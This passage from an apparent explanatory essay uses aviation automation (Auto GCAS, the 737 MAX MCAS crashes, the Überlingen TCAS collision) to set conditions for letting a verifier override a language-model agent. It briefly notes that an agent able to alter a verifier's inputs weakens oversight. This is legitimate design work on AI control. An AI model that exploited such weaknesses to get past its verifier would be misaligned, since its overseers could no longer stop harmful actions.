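The collision avoidance system ranks preventing collisions last among its priorities, so it won't start a recovery during aerial refuelling or landing, for instance, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a navigation fault could otherwise make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

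Engineers set the trigger point by experiment. Test pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The engineers measured how much longer the pilots could have waited and still just cleared the ground with a maximum recovery. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that left comes later than an alert pilot would have acted, so the pilot is unlikely to consider it a nuisance.

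Triggering late also makes the system's decision to take control more reliable. A pilot flying steeply towards a hill ten seconds before impact may well have a reason, but one still doing so a second before impact has probably lost consciousness or become disoriented. Waiting therefore lowers the probability that the general controller, here the pilot, is right, which makes the same crash prediction a stronger reason to override.

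The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller safety buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. An unconscious pilot can't interrupt a recovery, so allowing interruptions reduces protection very little in that case, but a disoriented pilot might end a recovery that was needed.

Airman Magazine reports that in development tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If these recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate is probably below 0.2 percent. That rate covers only recoveries that started, not dangers the system might miss.

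The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. Neither page is dated.

Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system, and experts don't always agree. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves in another aircraft, the F-22, while Lockheed Martin counted one. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded a warning and the pilot pulled up. All these counts also leave out needless recoveries, so they don't show how many overrides were harmful.

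### Why a needless rescue was the worse fault

The designers of Auto GCAS treated needless recoveries as a more serious fault than missed ones, even though a crash is far worse than an unwanted climb. A threshold weighted by harm would therefore seem to favour stepping in early, but the designers were partly concerned that pilots can turn the system off. One pilot in a study that Hobbs and colleagues cite expected that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off.

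Suppose one version of the system acts early and can prevent 98 percent of crashes when it is on, but it annoys pilots enough that it is off during half of the dangerous moments. It would then prevent 49 percent of crashes. A version that acts later and can prevent only 90 percent, but that pilots always leave on, would prevent nearly twice as many.

A false alarm can also create a new danger, such as a sudden 5 g climb in close formation, whereas a missed dive leaves the pilot no worse off than in an aircraft without the system, as long as the pilot wasn't counting on a rescue. Because real emergencies are rare, even a tiny false alarm rate could produce more needless recoveries than rescues.

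Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots with long experience of the system and found that they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. The interviews measured the pilots' acceptance of the system, not its safety. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively because they expect it to save them.

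Priorities can differ elsewhere. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than stopping for no reason, because people can almost always take the stairs.

### An automatic function with one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading from one sensor triggered the same function on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

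In their 2019 report, Indonesia's accident investigators listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among the causes. They also found that the designers had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, and that the manuals and training did not tell pilots about MCAS. The pilots could stop it by cutting off the electric trim, as a crew had done on the same aircraft the day before, but the ability to overrule a system is of little use to pilots who don't know what is acting on the aircraft.

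MCAS also had too much authority. When a pilot used the trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset and could activate again five seconds later, any number of times. In Simplex terms, the override itself was moving the aircraft out of the states from which the pilots could recover.

The redesigned version compares both sensors and switches itself off if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but MCAS can simply switch off because the aircraft can fly safely without it. A function that the aircraft needed to fly safely would require a third sensor.

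### A collision warning that one crew overruled

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the two aircraft's collision avoidance systems (TCAS) gave coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

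TCAS gave the correct instructions on this occasion, and it had better information than the controller. It had exchanged data directly with the other aircraft, while the controller could not see the instructions it had given the crews. But the Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller. Germany's accident investigators found in their 2004 report that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an addition.

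Consistently giving priority to either TCAS or the controller would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart vertically. If both had ignored it, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,000 feet below. The collision happened because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even when a controller contradicts it.

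### Conditions for a takeover

These cases suggest five conditions for letting a verifier take control by itself. The table shows how aviation meets each condition and how far a language-model agent can meet it.

| Condition | In aviation | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable hazard | Time left before a recovery would hit the ground | Easy for a spending limit, hard for misleading advice |
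| Independent, redundant inputs | Several sensors that the system compares | Possible with records the agent can't alter |
| Safe fallback | A familiar climb with wings level | Often undefined in the middle of a task |
| Bounded authority | One manoeuvre, which ends when the danger is over | Fairly easy to enforce in code |
| Known order of precedence | Pilots follow TCAS over the controller | Easy to write down, harder with several agents |

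A program can measure some hazards of an agent's work exactly, such as the size of a payment or the number of files a command would delete, and block the action whatever reasons the agent gives. No formula exists for other hazards, such as how close an email is to causing a serious misunderstanding, so the verifier is usually another language model, with the error rates described earlier. Those rates may be low enough for asking a person to look, but they are a weak basis for an automatic takeover.

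Making a verifier's inputs independent takes deliberate work. A verifier that reads the same tool report as the agent, as in the earlier archive example, is like a second copy of MCAS connected to the same sensor. Even a direct query to the database is independent only if the agent can't change what the query returns.

When several agents are involved, they all have to follow the same order of precedence. If a verifier tells one agent to release a booking and another to keep it, while a supervising model has told both to release it, the result depends on which instruction each agent follows. When some agents follow the verifier and others follow the supervising model, the result can be worse than if they had all followed either one, as happened at Überlingen.

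The safe fallback is probably the hardest condition to meet. Stopping is safe for a rover but not always for an agent. If a verifier stops an agent halfway through moving customer accounts to a new database, some accounts may be in both databases and others in neither, which could be worse than letting a slightly faulty transfer finish. Which state is safe depends on what the customers and the company need, so there is no general definition.

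Task designers can sometimes create a safe state. If the old database stays complete and in use until the new one has passed its checks, the agent can return to it at any point. The verifier then only has to confirm before each step that the agent will still be able to return afterwards, much as Mehmood and colleagues' checker always keeps a safe plan in reserve.

A sent message or a completed payment may be impossible to reverse, so the verifier has to intervene before the action happens. The usual fallback is to hold the action until a person approves it. Holding a newsletter overnight does little harm, but holding a flood warning could lead to deaths. Someone therefore has to decide in advance, for each kind of action, whether delay is the safe choice.
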